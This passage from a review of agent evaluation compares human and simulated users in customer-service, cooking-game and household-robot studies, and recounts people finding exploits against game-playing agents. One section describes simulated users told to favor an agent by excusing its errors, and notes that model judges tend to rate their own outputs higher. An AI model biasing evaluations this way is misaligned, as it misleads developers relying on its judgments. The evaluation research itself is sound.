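where *n*_b is the number of tasks in band *b*, *N* is the total number of tasks, and the two *p* terms are the success rates in that band. ECE stands for expected calibration error. It can't fall below zero, and chance differences push it up, so even a perfect simulator would score above zero. One group of participants compared with another gave 0.081.

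The User-Sim Index is the plain average of six scores out of 100: the four behavioral areas, (1 − ECE) × 100, and the agreement between simulated and human customers' survey answers. People compared with other people scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

Based on the component scores, communication style accounts for 7.1 points of that 16.7-point difference, survey answers for 3.9, and the agent's success rates for only 0.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indexes, 60.3, but its ECE was 0.081, so it matched people's success rates as closely as one group of people matched another. Even a simulator that doesn't sound human at all may therefore be a reasonable choice for a developer who wants to know how often an agent will fail.

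### Attempts to make simulators more human

Zhou and colleagues rewrote the GPT-5-mini simulator's instructions to make it behave more like people. The new instructions told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and emotional messages became rarer even though the simulator had been told to show frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

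Kantharuban and Mueller reanalyzed most of the same human conversations and tested more elaborate prompting methods. They found a similar conflict between sounding human and producing human results. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the underlying model, PPol, a method that searches for realistic customer descriptions, scored best on one measure of naturalness. But the agent's success rate with PPol's customers differed from its rate with people by 34 points, compared with 21 points for the same model with no added personality. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, which derives its instructions from examples of real conversations, reduced the difference to 12 points.

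Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o, which played the customer, to use polite phrases only once or twice per conversation. This brought simulated success rates closer to those of some groups of participants and further from those of others. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city lowered calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans.

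### Why the agent did better with simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues say that simulated customers put the agent in "easy mode" by volunteering information, staying cooperative and never losing patience. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) casts doubt on the claim about information. It tested the same agent, built on GPT-5.5, with seven language models playing the customer in 375 tasks from newer versions of the benchmark. The customers most often broke their instructions by disclosing something before the agent asked for it, as when one opened a conversation by giving a name and phone number. When customers did this, the agent's success rate was about 4 points lower on average, though the direction of the difference varied by simulator and subject area.

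When customers disclosed information early, the agent's score did not rise, but it made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations because it had less to look up. The test therefore measured less of the agent's ability to find information. Changes to the goal mattered far more, and the agent's success rate dropped by about 52 points when a customer stopped early, gave up on the goal or accepted an outcome that the instructions ruled out.

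This suggests another explanation for the human result: people may follow the instructions less completely than a good language model does. Kantharuban and Mueller's figures allow a rough test. After they excluded failures due to users or the test environment, the agent's success rate was 75 percent with people, 81 percent with GPT-5.4 Mini playing the customer without an added personality, 84 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and 53 percent with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. So participants' lapses don't explain the whole gap between people and the stronger models, and the agent itself seems to have made somewhat more mistakes with people. These estimates depend, however, on another model's judgment of who was at fault.

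Some simulated customers also do not follow instructions well. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulator using Qwen3 235B failed to complete 137 of 500 workflows. In half of the errors in those conversations, the simulator departed from the goal, such as by skipping a step or using a fallback too soon. A redesigned simulator failed in 34. The database check can miss such errors because the customer may take a shortcut and still reach the correct final state. Jain and Sandhu found a breach of the customer's instructions in 24.4 percent of successful conversations, and *ARGUS* (2026) reports a false positive rate as high as 64.7 percent for one weak simulator.

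The choice of simulator can matter as much as the choice between simulators and people. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, the average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent, depending only on which model played the customer. That 15.2-point range is slightly wider than the gap between people and the most favorable simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports much less sensitivity in a different benchmark for tool-using agents, with a standard deviation of about two points across simulator models. Comparisons between people and simulated customers in τ-bench need several simulator models, because people could look like hard customers compared with one model and easy customers compared with another.

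### Are the hardest tasks easier with people?

Seshadri and colleagues concluded that simulated customers make agents look too weak on the hardest tasks. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They then selected 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Each participant played the customer in four of these tasks, with the same agent.

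On the three tasks where the agent had failed every time with simulated customers, it succeeded in 30.8 percent of the conversations with American participants, compared with 45.2 percent across all 18 tasks. On the tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers three times out of five, it succeeded in 39.0 percent of the conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues calculated a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that compares the simulated and human success rates at each of the six difficulty levels and weights the differences by the number of human conversations. The error was 15.1 percentage points.

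Task selection explains some of this. An agent that succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Some of the tasks with no successes probably failed by chance, and would have done better in a second round even with the same simulated customer.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the effect of selection. Suppose that before selection, tasks were equally likely to have any true success rate from 0 to 100 percent. After *k* successes in five runs, the expected rate in new runs is then (*k* + 1)/7. For the hardest tasks, which had no successes, that is about 14 percent, so selection would explain almost half of the rise to 30.8 percent. For tasks with three successes, it is about 57 percent, so selection would explain very little of the drop to 39.0 percent. The claim that simulators overestimate success on moderately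 hard tasks therefore holds up better.

Under the same assumption, a perfect simulator would have an expected calibration error of about 8.6 points, because the easiest tasks would also get worse in a second round. If more of the true success rates are close to 0 or 100 percent, the figure drops to about 5. Either way, the reported 15.1 points include a good deal of error unrelated to the difference between simulators and people. With only three tasks at each level, one unusual task can also change a result substantially. The 30.8 percent could come from one task that nearly always succeeded with people and two that never did.

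The experiment with fewer polite phrases has the same weakness. After the change, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which Seshadri and colleagues take as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt. But under the simple model, we would expect about 11 tasks to move even if the original prompt were rerun. The researchers could address this with little extra work by running the original simulator again on the 18 tasks and comparing people with the new runs.

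### Dialect and age

The comparisons between groups of people avoid this problem because every group attempted tasks from the same pool. American participants who said they mainly spoke Standard American English succeeded about 11 percentage points more often than speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

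The gap in success rates between speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English was wider among older participants. Between the 18 to 34 age group and the 55 and over group, success rose from 49.2 to 52.1 percent for speakers of Standard American English but fell from 41.0 to 33.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Simulated customers also had a higher calibration error for this dialect, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for Standard American English. Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5 and 46.2 percent, and the differences between countries were not significant.

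The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong product, in 39.0 percent of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2 percent for speakers of Standard American English. The agent may have misunderstood the first group more often, or those participants may have given it different details. The two groups' messages were about equally long and polite, so length and politeness don't explain the difference.

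The study also can't separate the effects of dialect and race, because the researchers recruited only Black speakers of one dialect and White speakers of the other. Participants described their everyday speech in a questionnaire, which doesn't establish how they typed to the agent. Still, an average success rate with one default simulator would not have revealed such a gap. A developer would have to test for it with real participants or with simulated ones that reproduce each group's writing well enough.

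### Who caused the failure?

Participants played customers from written instructions and may have copied phrases from the script that no customer would use. The script also affects the scores directly, because a participant who changes their mind, as a real customer might, fails the test.

Zhou and colleagues tried to filter out poor role-playing by having GPT-5 grade each conversation on whether the participant had followed the instructions, played the part naturally and answered the survey responsibly. They kept only the conversations that passed. When checked against 51 conversations that one of the researchers had labeled by hand, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 good ones and accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones. The agent's success rate of 63.6 percent therefore covers only conversations that GPT-5 passed.

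This filter may be another reason Kantharuban and Mueller blamed users for a much smaller share of failures than Seshadri and colleagues did. It may also have removed some useful tests of the agent. Someone who wanders off the subject or invents a detail is playing the customer poorly, but many real customers will do both.

Zhou and colleagues use one participant's mistake to illustrate how people react to the agent's mistakes. In an airline task, the customer gave a reservation number and the agent opened that reservation. The customer then wrote that it was the wrong one and rejected further requests for confirmation. Zhou and colleagues describe the agent as retrieving the wrong reservation and the human as showing frustration, but the agent had opened the one the customer asked for. Kantharuban and Mueller classify the failure as the customer's, noting that the person also asked for four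 bags instead of three and left out a required change of passenger. The transcript shows a person behaving less helpfully than GPT-4o did in the same task, but it isn't evidence of a weakness in the agent.

Another problem is that the automatic score often differed from the customers' own judgments. In the survey, people judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Across the 495 conversations, these percentages imply about 127 disagreements of the first kind and about 104 of the second, together nearly half of the total. In some of the conversations that people judged unsuccessful, however, the agent may have been right to refuse the request.

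The customer's judgment and the program's check can both be wrong. A customer can't see the database and may be happy with a refund that company policy forbids. The program accepts only one final state, even if another would have suited the customer just as well, and later audits of τ-bench have found faulty tasks and scoring rules. Zhou and colleagues point out that these faults were the same for people and simulators. The faults may still have affected the two sets of scores differently. If people are more willing than language models to accept a reasonable alternative, a rule that allows only one exact outcome will penalize their conversations more often, and the agent's score with people will understate how well it did.

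### Failures seen only with people

Neither team identified a type of failure that occurred only with people. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, only the proportions of the error types differed. The agent took unnecessary actions in 5.6 percent of conversations with simulated customers and in 7.6 to 13.3 percent of those with people, depending on the group. It gave wrong or incomplete information in 31.4 percent of simulated conversations and in 12.2 to 23.6 percent of human ones. A developer who relied on the simulated customers would have seen both problems but might have fixed them in the wrong order.

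More specific categories could still reveal a difference. Kantharuban and Mueller looked at tasks where the agent was at fault for failures with both a person and the corresponding simulated customer, and checked whether the failure mode was the same. Agreement was low, with their best simulator scoring 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some disagreement is expected, since two people attempting the same task may also run into different failures. The data include up to three human conversations per task, so it would be possible to measure how often that happens.

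The best candidate for a weakness that only people exposed is minor. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent reported an authentication error and asked again. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, it gave the same facts in two full sentences, and the agent found the order immediately. The person needed eight turns to finish, compared with three for the simulator.

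The agent may have trouble reading a bare name and number, which would matter because people often write this way. Or it may have made a random mistake unrelated to the wording. A tester could find out which by sending each version 50 times. If the short one fails more often, the tester can add it to the scripts and check for that fault from then on without a person. The most practical use of a modest number of human conversations is probably as a source of wordings and situations to repeat with programs.

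### Testing the simulated customers

A team that can't afford many conversations with people has to decide how far to trust its simulated users. It can test whether people can tell them apart from real users. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four judges read pairs of sessions and chose the one they thought involved a real user. They picked the simulated one 46 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

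But *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks and found a large gap. The two findings are compatible because each simulated session may look plausible on its own while the whole set covers only some of the ways people behave. A judge who reads two sessions at a time is unlikely to notice which behaviors are missing from a set of hundreds.

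*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether tests of user simulators detect faults. The team, separate from the one behind the User-Sim Index, took real sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, games and other projects, and had a simulated user repeat each project with a new agent. They then damaged the simulator in ten ways, such as making it pursue a different goal, stop too early or approve broken work. A set of tests detected a fault if at least one of its scores was reliably lower for the damaged simulator than for the normal one.

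The tests from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and those from the VISTA toolkit detected five. The behavioral part of the User-Sim Index detected none, but the comparison is slightly unfair to it because the index was designed for short customer-service chats and the new test used longer projects. Some scores moved in the wrong direction. When the simulated user approved broken work, VISTA almost always rated the damaged simulator above the normal one.

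All four sets of tests missed favoritism, which the researchers created by telling the simulated user to excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback. Such a user can sound natural and pursue the right goal in every conversation, so tests that examine conversations one by one miss the bias. It shows up only when someone compares agents, because it raises the favored one's ranking. Language models are known to rate their own output more highly when they act as judges, so a simulated user might favor an agent built on the same model without being told to.

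Even an undamaged simulator can be a poor judge. In one example, a user had asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both image files, while another supplied only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". τ-bench partly avoids this problem because it bases its score on the database, not the customer's opinion, but a biased customer could still help a favored agent by correcting its mistakes.

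The new team's tests detected all ten faults, but the same people designed both the faults and the tests, which makes the result less impressive. To detect favoritism, the team compares the ranking of agents from simulated sessions with a ranking based on real users' reactions. This comparison works well when every session with the favored agents is biased, but does barely better than chance when only a tenth of them are.

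Testing whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users requires data from real users with several agents. Both τ-bench studies used a single agent in their human conversations, so they can't show whether people would rank competing agents differently. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had about 1,000 real sessions for each of nine agents. The simulator whose overall behavior most resembled that of real users put 10 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the wrong order. The best simulator for ranking, from SimulatorArena, got 6 pairs wrong, so about one time in six, a developer who used it to choose between two of those agents would pick the one that real users liked less.

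## People as teammates of simulated robots and game agents

In studies of teammates, each participant usually works with several agents, so researchers can check whether people and programs rank the agents in the same order, which the τ-bench studies couldn't do. Most teammate studies use a cooking game, and they began because agents that had learned to work very well with copies of themselves often worked badly with people.

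### Two cooks in a ring-shaped corridor

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a research version of the video game Overcooked in which cooking takes only a few steps. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. In a layout called Coordination Ring, the floor is a narrow loop around a counter, with onions at the bottom left and pots at the top right. The cooks can't walk through each other, so it helps if they go around in the same direction.

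Developers often train such agents by self-play, the method behind some of the driving programs described earlier. Each agent plays with a copy of itself, and both are rewarded for their shared score. At first both move almost at random. Sooner or later both happen to circle clockwise, deliver a soup, and become slightly more likely to go clockwise again. If one then tries the other direction, it runs into its partner and the team earns less. Once the pair has found a way of playing that works, neither gains by trying another one alone, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Training ends with two cooks that always go clockwise, though a second run with different random numbers may produce two that always go counterclockwise.

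When a person takes the copy's place and carries an onion counterclockwise, the two cooks meet head-on. The agent has had little practice at backing up, because by the end of training its partner was never in the way. Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep colliding with people until the person gave way.

The problem is that self-play rewards an agent only for playing well with a copy of itself. Let *S*(*a*, *b*) be the average score when *a* and *b* play together. Self-play looks for an agent π that maximizes *S*(π, π), but the agent's score with a person *h* is *S*(π, *h*). Suppose a lap is worth 1 if both cooks go the same way and 0 if they don't. An agent that always goes clockwise averages 1 with its copy and 0.5 with a person who is equally likely to go either way. An agent that watched its partner and followed could score close to 1 with either, but self-play gives agents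 no reason to learn this.

Assuming that the other player will play perfectly is safer in competitive games than in cooperative ones, because an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake, while an agent that plans for a perfect teammate expects 8 points and gets 1 when the teammate makes a mistake.

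Researchers can detect clashing habits without recruiting anyone by pairing agents from separate training runs, a test called *cross-play*. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained each kind of agent ten times. The table compares ordinary self-play with their method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), which penalizes practice partners for entering certain situations, such as standing in a particular spot. The partners then find workable detours that the agent has to cope with.

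| Kitchen layout | Self-play agent with its own copy | Self-play agent with one from another run | SBC agent with its own copy | SBC agent with one from another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | 500 | 493 |

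Changing the partner cuts the self-play agent's score in Coordination Ring from about 14 soups to two. It makes almost no difference in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a separate side of the kitchen. Programs acting as partners expose this failure clearly, so human partners aren't needed to find it.

### The 2019 study with people

Carroll and colleagues compared a self-play agent, an agent trained in a small population of agents, and an agent trained with a model of human play. They used recordings of people cooking together, about 16 games per layout. Half of the recordings went into the human model that the third agent trained with, and the rest went into a separate "proxy human" reserved for testing.

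Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk then played all five layouts, with each person paired with only one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over the agents trained by self-play (*p* = 0.01) and population training (*p* < 0.01) was statistically significant.

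The proxy human had favored the same agent by a wider margin. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the margin shrank with real people because they learned the other agents' habits. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent kept trying to carry soup out by one route even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. The proxy couldn't learn, but a rule made it move at random after three steps in the same place, so when it and an agent blocked each other, it got free by luck. The two tests also used slightly different agents, because the team later improved the training settings and reran only the simulations.

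Some participants, knowing they were playing with AI, didn't try to cook. They watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. The team discarded 41 games, including these and some in which people did nothing or the recording was too short. With the discarded games included, the human-model agent's lead over self-play was no longer significant (*p* = 0.06). A developer looking for failures would want to see the games in which people got in the agent's way, as well as the collisions that the Delft team set aside.

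### Newer agents and human partners

Later researchers mostly tried to give agents more varied practice. Fictitious co-play (FCP) uses partners from several training runs, including partly trained versions that play badly. E3T mixes random moves into the partner's play. Jha and colleagues' Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) keeps self-play but constantly changes the kitchen, so memorized routes don't help. They tested it with 80 people, 40 on each of two difficult layouts that CEC had not trained on. People scored significantly more with CEC than with FCP, but less than with E3T, which had trained on those layouts.

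Kang and colleagues had 40 people play 35 one-minute games each, covering seven kinds of agent and all five layouts. Their SBC agent scored highest on every layout. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called CECP in varied kitchens with varied partners. CECP also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires anticipating the partner's move. Each of 73 people played one game with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, although four of those had trained on the test layouts and CECP had not.

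CECP predicted the moves of higher-scoring participants more accurately. Skilled players may be easier to predict, or good predictions may raise the score. Either way, a tester looking for failures might start with beginners. The study included neither SBC nor E3T, so it doesn't show whether CECP is the best available partner.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a larger experiment with 119 people and agents slowed to the speed of an average human player. Teams scored higher with an agent that infers its partner's strategy than with two alternatives. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports the same results, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes a study with 30 people in which some teams had two people and one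 agent. The agent in such a team may have to adapt to habits that the two people have already formed.

These studies show that newer agents work better with people than earlier ones did, but not that they match a human partner, because the participants in the studies by Jha, Kang and Zhang and their colleagues never played with one another. Older evidence that agents can match human partners is encouraging but narrow. In 2019, the agent trained with a human model beat pairs of people on some layouts. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), one agent slightly outscored an expert human partner in Coordination Ring (*p* = 0.045).

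In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out shared strategies, while the scores of people playing with an agent stayed flat. A test with one short game per partner could make an agent look closer to a human teammate than it would after an hour of play. The original Overcooked may also be too easy a test. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that it is inadequate for comparing methods of coordinating with new partners, and introduces kitchens in which a cook may see only the adjacent squares.

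### A robot helper in a simulated home

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator for household robots, set in furnished homes, where a person can control a humanoid figure by keyboard and mouse or in virtual reality. In the study, thirty people used the keyboard and mouse to move two objects to new places in the house. A simulated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, could help them.

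Everyone did the task ten times alone and ten times with each of two robots. One robot had learned alongside a single simulated partner. The other had trained with three programmed partners: one that moved the first object, one that moved the second, and one that moved either or both. The researchers also tested the robots with ten automated partners, most of which the robots had not trained with. Some of these partners had learned their behavior, others followed a plan, and one stood still.

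Efficiency in the table is

100 × (steps the person needs alone) / (steps with the robot),

so a score above 100 means that the robot helped. For automated partners, the comparison is with the simulated partner working alone.

| Measure | Robot trained with one partner | Robot trained with three |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with automated partners | 50.9% | 71.8% |
| Efficiency with automated partners | 106 | 102 |
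| Tasks completed with people | 100% | 100% |
| Efficiency with people | 134 | 123 |
| Share of objects the robot moved, with people | 36% | 44% |

People needed about 1,253 steps alone, 937 with the first robot and 1,015 with the second, and both reductions were significant. The robots collided with the person in 12 and 13 percent of the rounds.

### Choosing the same agent

The robots ranked in the same order with automated partners as with people, both on efficiency and on how many of the objects each robot moved. Puig and colleagues conclude that automated tests can indicate how robots will rank with people. If so, a developer could use automated partners to compare dozens of robots and run human trials only on the best few.

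With only two robots, however, a random ranking would match the human ranking half the time. The difference in steps with people narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). With automated partners, the efficiency scores differed by only four points, even though the first robot helped some partners a great deal and slowed others down. Task completion gives a different ranking. It was 21 points higher for the second robot with automated partners, while people finished every task with both robots. A developer who relied on completion with automated partners would therefore have chosen the robot that was, if anything, slower with people.

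The Overcooked results are also mixed. In the studies by Kang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, the same agent came first both with programs that imitate people and with real people. But Jha and colleagues found that CEC beat E3T in cross-play, while people scored higher with E3T. Their cross-play average covered five layouts and the human games only two, but this probably doesn't explain the reversal, since Kang and colleagues later found CEC ahead of E3T in cross-play on each of those two layouts.

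Participants nevertheless preferred CEC. They found it more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC goes along with what the person is doing, which lowers the score when the person has a poor strategy. So whether cross-play led to the wrong choice of agent depends on whether the developer cares more about the score or about the human partner's experience.

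The results from Kang and colleagues also look less consistent below first place. In cross-play, averaged over the five layouts, FCP ranked second of six methods with 224 points, and E3T ranked fifth with 126. In games with people, however, the researchers counted 2.6 deliveries per game for E3T and 1.4 for FCP. These may be the agent's own deliveries and not the team's, because 2.6 soups would need almost eight potatoes (the ingredient in this version) and the researchers counted only 7.3 going into the pots. If so, people may have served more soup themselves when they played with FCP.

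According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people. The paper describes a planned study in which 100 people will play with ten separately trained versions of each of four types of agent. That would give a much better estimate of the rankings' predictive value than another comparison of two robots.

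### Finding the same failures

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show a developer what needs fixing. In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues noticed similar problems with the proxy human and with real people, including agents that wouldn't give way. In the simulated homes, people worked around a failure that appeared with automated partners. The robot trained with one partner had learned to fetch one object and leave the other. When its new partner went for the same object, nobody fetched the other one and the team failed. People saw what the robot was doing and fetched the other object, or stepped aside to let it pass.

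The perfect completion rate with people therefore partly reflects their flexibility. It is encouraging if all of the robot's users will be able to adapt, but the automated test gives a more useful warning of problems for someone who can reach only one of the objects.

People can also have preferences that no automated partner acts on. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes extra moves, so partners trained to maximize points all cook onions. A person who dislikes onions may collect only tomatoes, and an FCP agent, which has never played with such a partner, ruins the soup. A scripted partner that picks only tomatoes would reveal this failure, whereas adding more partners trained to maximize points would not. Somebody has to think of that script first, and watching people play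 is one way to get the idea.

Some developers now script the difficult behavior directly. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests language-model agents on three versions of each task. The agent first works alone with all the facts, then usually with a scripted teammate that behaves well, and finally with one that causes trouble, for example by withholding a key fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Only tasks the agent can complete alone count toward its score, so the test separates poor teamwork from lack of ability. The scripts make the trouble repeatable but cover only the kinds their writers chose.

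A language model can also stand in for the person, as it does in customer-service tests. In *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user gives a humanoid robot requests and may change them while the robot is moving. The user follows a fixed workflow that determines what it may ask for and has a persona that determines how it asks. The robot's agent succeeded in 84.8 percent of 164 simulated cases with one model and 91.5 percent with another. On a physical robot, it completed 63.3 percent of full tasks.

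The gap between those figures doesn't measure the simulated user's realism, because the tasks and the robot's environment changed as well. An independent program judged the simulated runs, but correctly judging whether the robot delivered a drink doesn't show whether a person would have interrupted the robot at that moment. Having people make the requests in a few dozen of the same 164 cases would test this directly.

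## People trying to beat game-playing agents

In the first Overcooked study with people, the researchers discarded games in which participants stopped cooking and tried to make the agent fail. In a competitive game, opponents are supposed to look for ways to make the agent fail. Between 2017 and 2019, several teams of developers let people play against agents that had already beaten strong players, and each time somebody found a way to win. These agents are old, so how often they lost is weak evidence of how current ones would do. But the matches show how people look for a weakness and what helps them find one.

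### Crouching at the edge of the stage

In the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, players try to knock each other off a platform. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (2017), Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum trained a neural network to play one character on one platform. It learned by fighting older versions of itself for two weeks, and the team then took it to two major tournaments. In the results they list against ten ranked professionals, the network scored 65 knockouts and lost 36 lives.

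The network could react in 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200, so it had the advantage in a straightforward fight. One player instead crouched at the edge of the platform. The network stopped attacking and eventually fell off the other side.

Firoiu and colleagues suggest that the network had never met this tactic, because its only opponents had been its own past versions. Self-play corrects a weakness only if the copies run into it. Suppose that a certain situation comes up in a fraction *f* of self-play games, and that the agent handles it so badly that its chance of winning falls by *c*. The weakness then costs the agent about

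*f* × *c*

wins per training game. If *f* is one in 100,000 and *c* is 0.9 (both invented), that is one extra loss in about 111,000 games, which training will hardly register. An opponent who can create the situation at will gains the full 0.9 every time. A copy could stumble on the trick too, but it would have to keep crouching until the trick worked, and random variation rarely produces a long run of moves that look pointless.

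A person can start by guessing what the agent has never encountered. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, an account of a later agent, includes advice to forget about mechanical skill and use the game's items and hidden areas in ways the agent "won't expect". If the guess leads to a win, repeating the tactic against a frozen agent shows whether that win was luck. The player can also tell other people, who can start from the discovery.

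Firoiu and colleagues then trained six networks, each playing a different character, against one another, and none showed the fault. Later networks that trained against these six found no similar trick, so the team tentatively declared the weakness resolved. Before relying on that conclusion, a developer would want to know whether the same kind of training finds the crouch when used against the original network.

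A trained opponent might also find tricks of this sort. Against the game's built-in computer opponent, networks trained with one learning algorithm consistently moved to the edge of the stage and lured it into killing itself. Networks trained with another algorithm beat the same opponent by attacking and counterattacking much as people do. So if one trained opponent fails to find a trick, another might still find one.

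### Professionals lose to the 2017 Dota 2 agent

Dota 2 is usually a game between two teams of five, but it also has a one-against-one version. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Small computer-controlled fighters, called creeps, leave each base in waves and attack any enemies they meet, and towers guard the way. In the one-against-one version, a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or by destroying a tower.

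OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes its one-against-one agent's matches around that year's world championship, The International. Over five days, the agent won 26 of 27 games against six current or former professionals. Sumail, a top one-against-one player, lost 6–0 and called the agent unbeatable. But OpenAI was changing the agent between matches, and Sumail won two of three games against the previous day's version.

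The one loss among the 27 came from an unusual purchase. Players buy items during the game, and OpenAI had trained the agent on only a few dozen approved shopping lists. None included an early magic wand, which stores charges when an enemy uses abilities in view and lets its owner spend them to recover health. A professional called Pajkatt bought one, lured the agent into a fight that the agent seemed likely to win, and healed. The agent usually judged well who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. OpenAI then added the purchase to the training list.

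Pajkatt's win exposed a gap that OpenAI's staff had created by choosing the lists, and no amount of self-play could have filled it. Self-play did remove another weakness that week. The newest version began losing a lot of health at the start of games, and the developers considered going back to an earlier one. Then they realized that it was baiting its copies into attacking. With more self-play, the agent learned to counter the bait. Self-play can correct a weakness once a copy starts exploiting it, but only if the training rules allow copies to try the exploit.

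Human players had exposed gaps in training even earlier. According to OpenAI (2018), its first agent, in March 2017, defeated other programs but became confused when it played people. The developers then randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began to beat people. Later, a test player began to beat the one-against-one agent consistently. The developers increased the random variation, and the tester began to lose. They didn't have to work out how the tester had been winning, but fixing the problem this way would make it hard to know which weakness they had fixed.

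### Over 1,000 games against the public

OpenAI also let anyone at the championship play the agent, and people played more than 1,000 games, trying to beat it any way they could. According to the technology site htxt, there were 50 prizes for beating it, each a set of decorations for the hero Shadow Fiend, and players had claimed them all by the end of the night. The gaming site Dot Esports reports that it was non-professionals who worked out the agent's weaknesses.

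OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three kinds. In one, the player led the agent's creeps away by going behind the agent's outer towers and attacking the creeps just as they appeared. The creeps then chased the player instead of advancing. After doing this to wave after wave, the player was running around the map with dozens of creeps behind. Meanwhile the player's own creeps could wear down the agent's tower, and the player won without having to outfight the agent.

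Other players bought two cheap items at the start: an Orb of Venom, which slows enemies its owner hits, and a Wind Lace, which makes its owner faster. Heroes are weak at that stage, and the agent couldn't outrun a player with both items. The player got a quick kill but still had to use that early lead to get a second.

The remaining method took a lot of skill. Shadow Fiend has an attack called Shadowraze that hits a spot at a set distance in front of the hero. Several players killed the agent in the first moments of the game by landing three to five Shadowrazes in quick succession. They had skill ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, well above the 5,500 that OpenAI elsewhere places at the 99th percentile.

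Leading the creeps away is the clearest failure mode of the three, because a player who understood what was happening could stop it. The Shadowraze attack is a weaker example. Someone who lands that many accurate hits might also kill a capable human opponent, so the win may show the player's skill more than a fault in the agent. Players also tried tricks that failed, including an attempt to distract the agent with the courier, the animal that delivers items.

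OpenAI doesn't report how many games people won, or how many wins came from each method. The 50 prizes suggest at least 50 wins, but most of them could have come from one trick that spread among the players. Even so, people found tricks that the scripted program and the copies of the agent OpenAI had used as opponents did not. A program trained specifically to beat the agent might have found some of them too.

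OpenAI expected to fix these weaknesses by adding the missing situations to training, as it had done for the one with the wand. It didn't expect this to work for the full game, where five players on each side can produce far more odd situations than anyone could list.

### The OpenAI Five Arena

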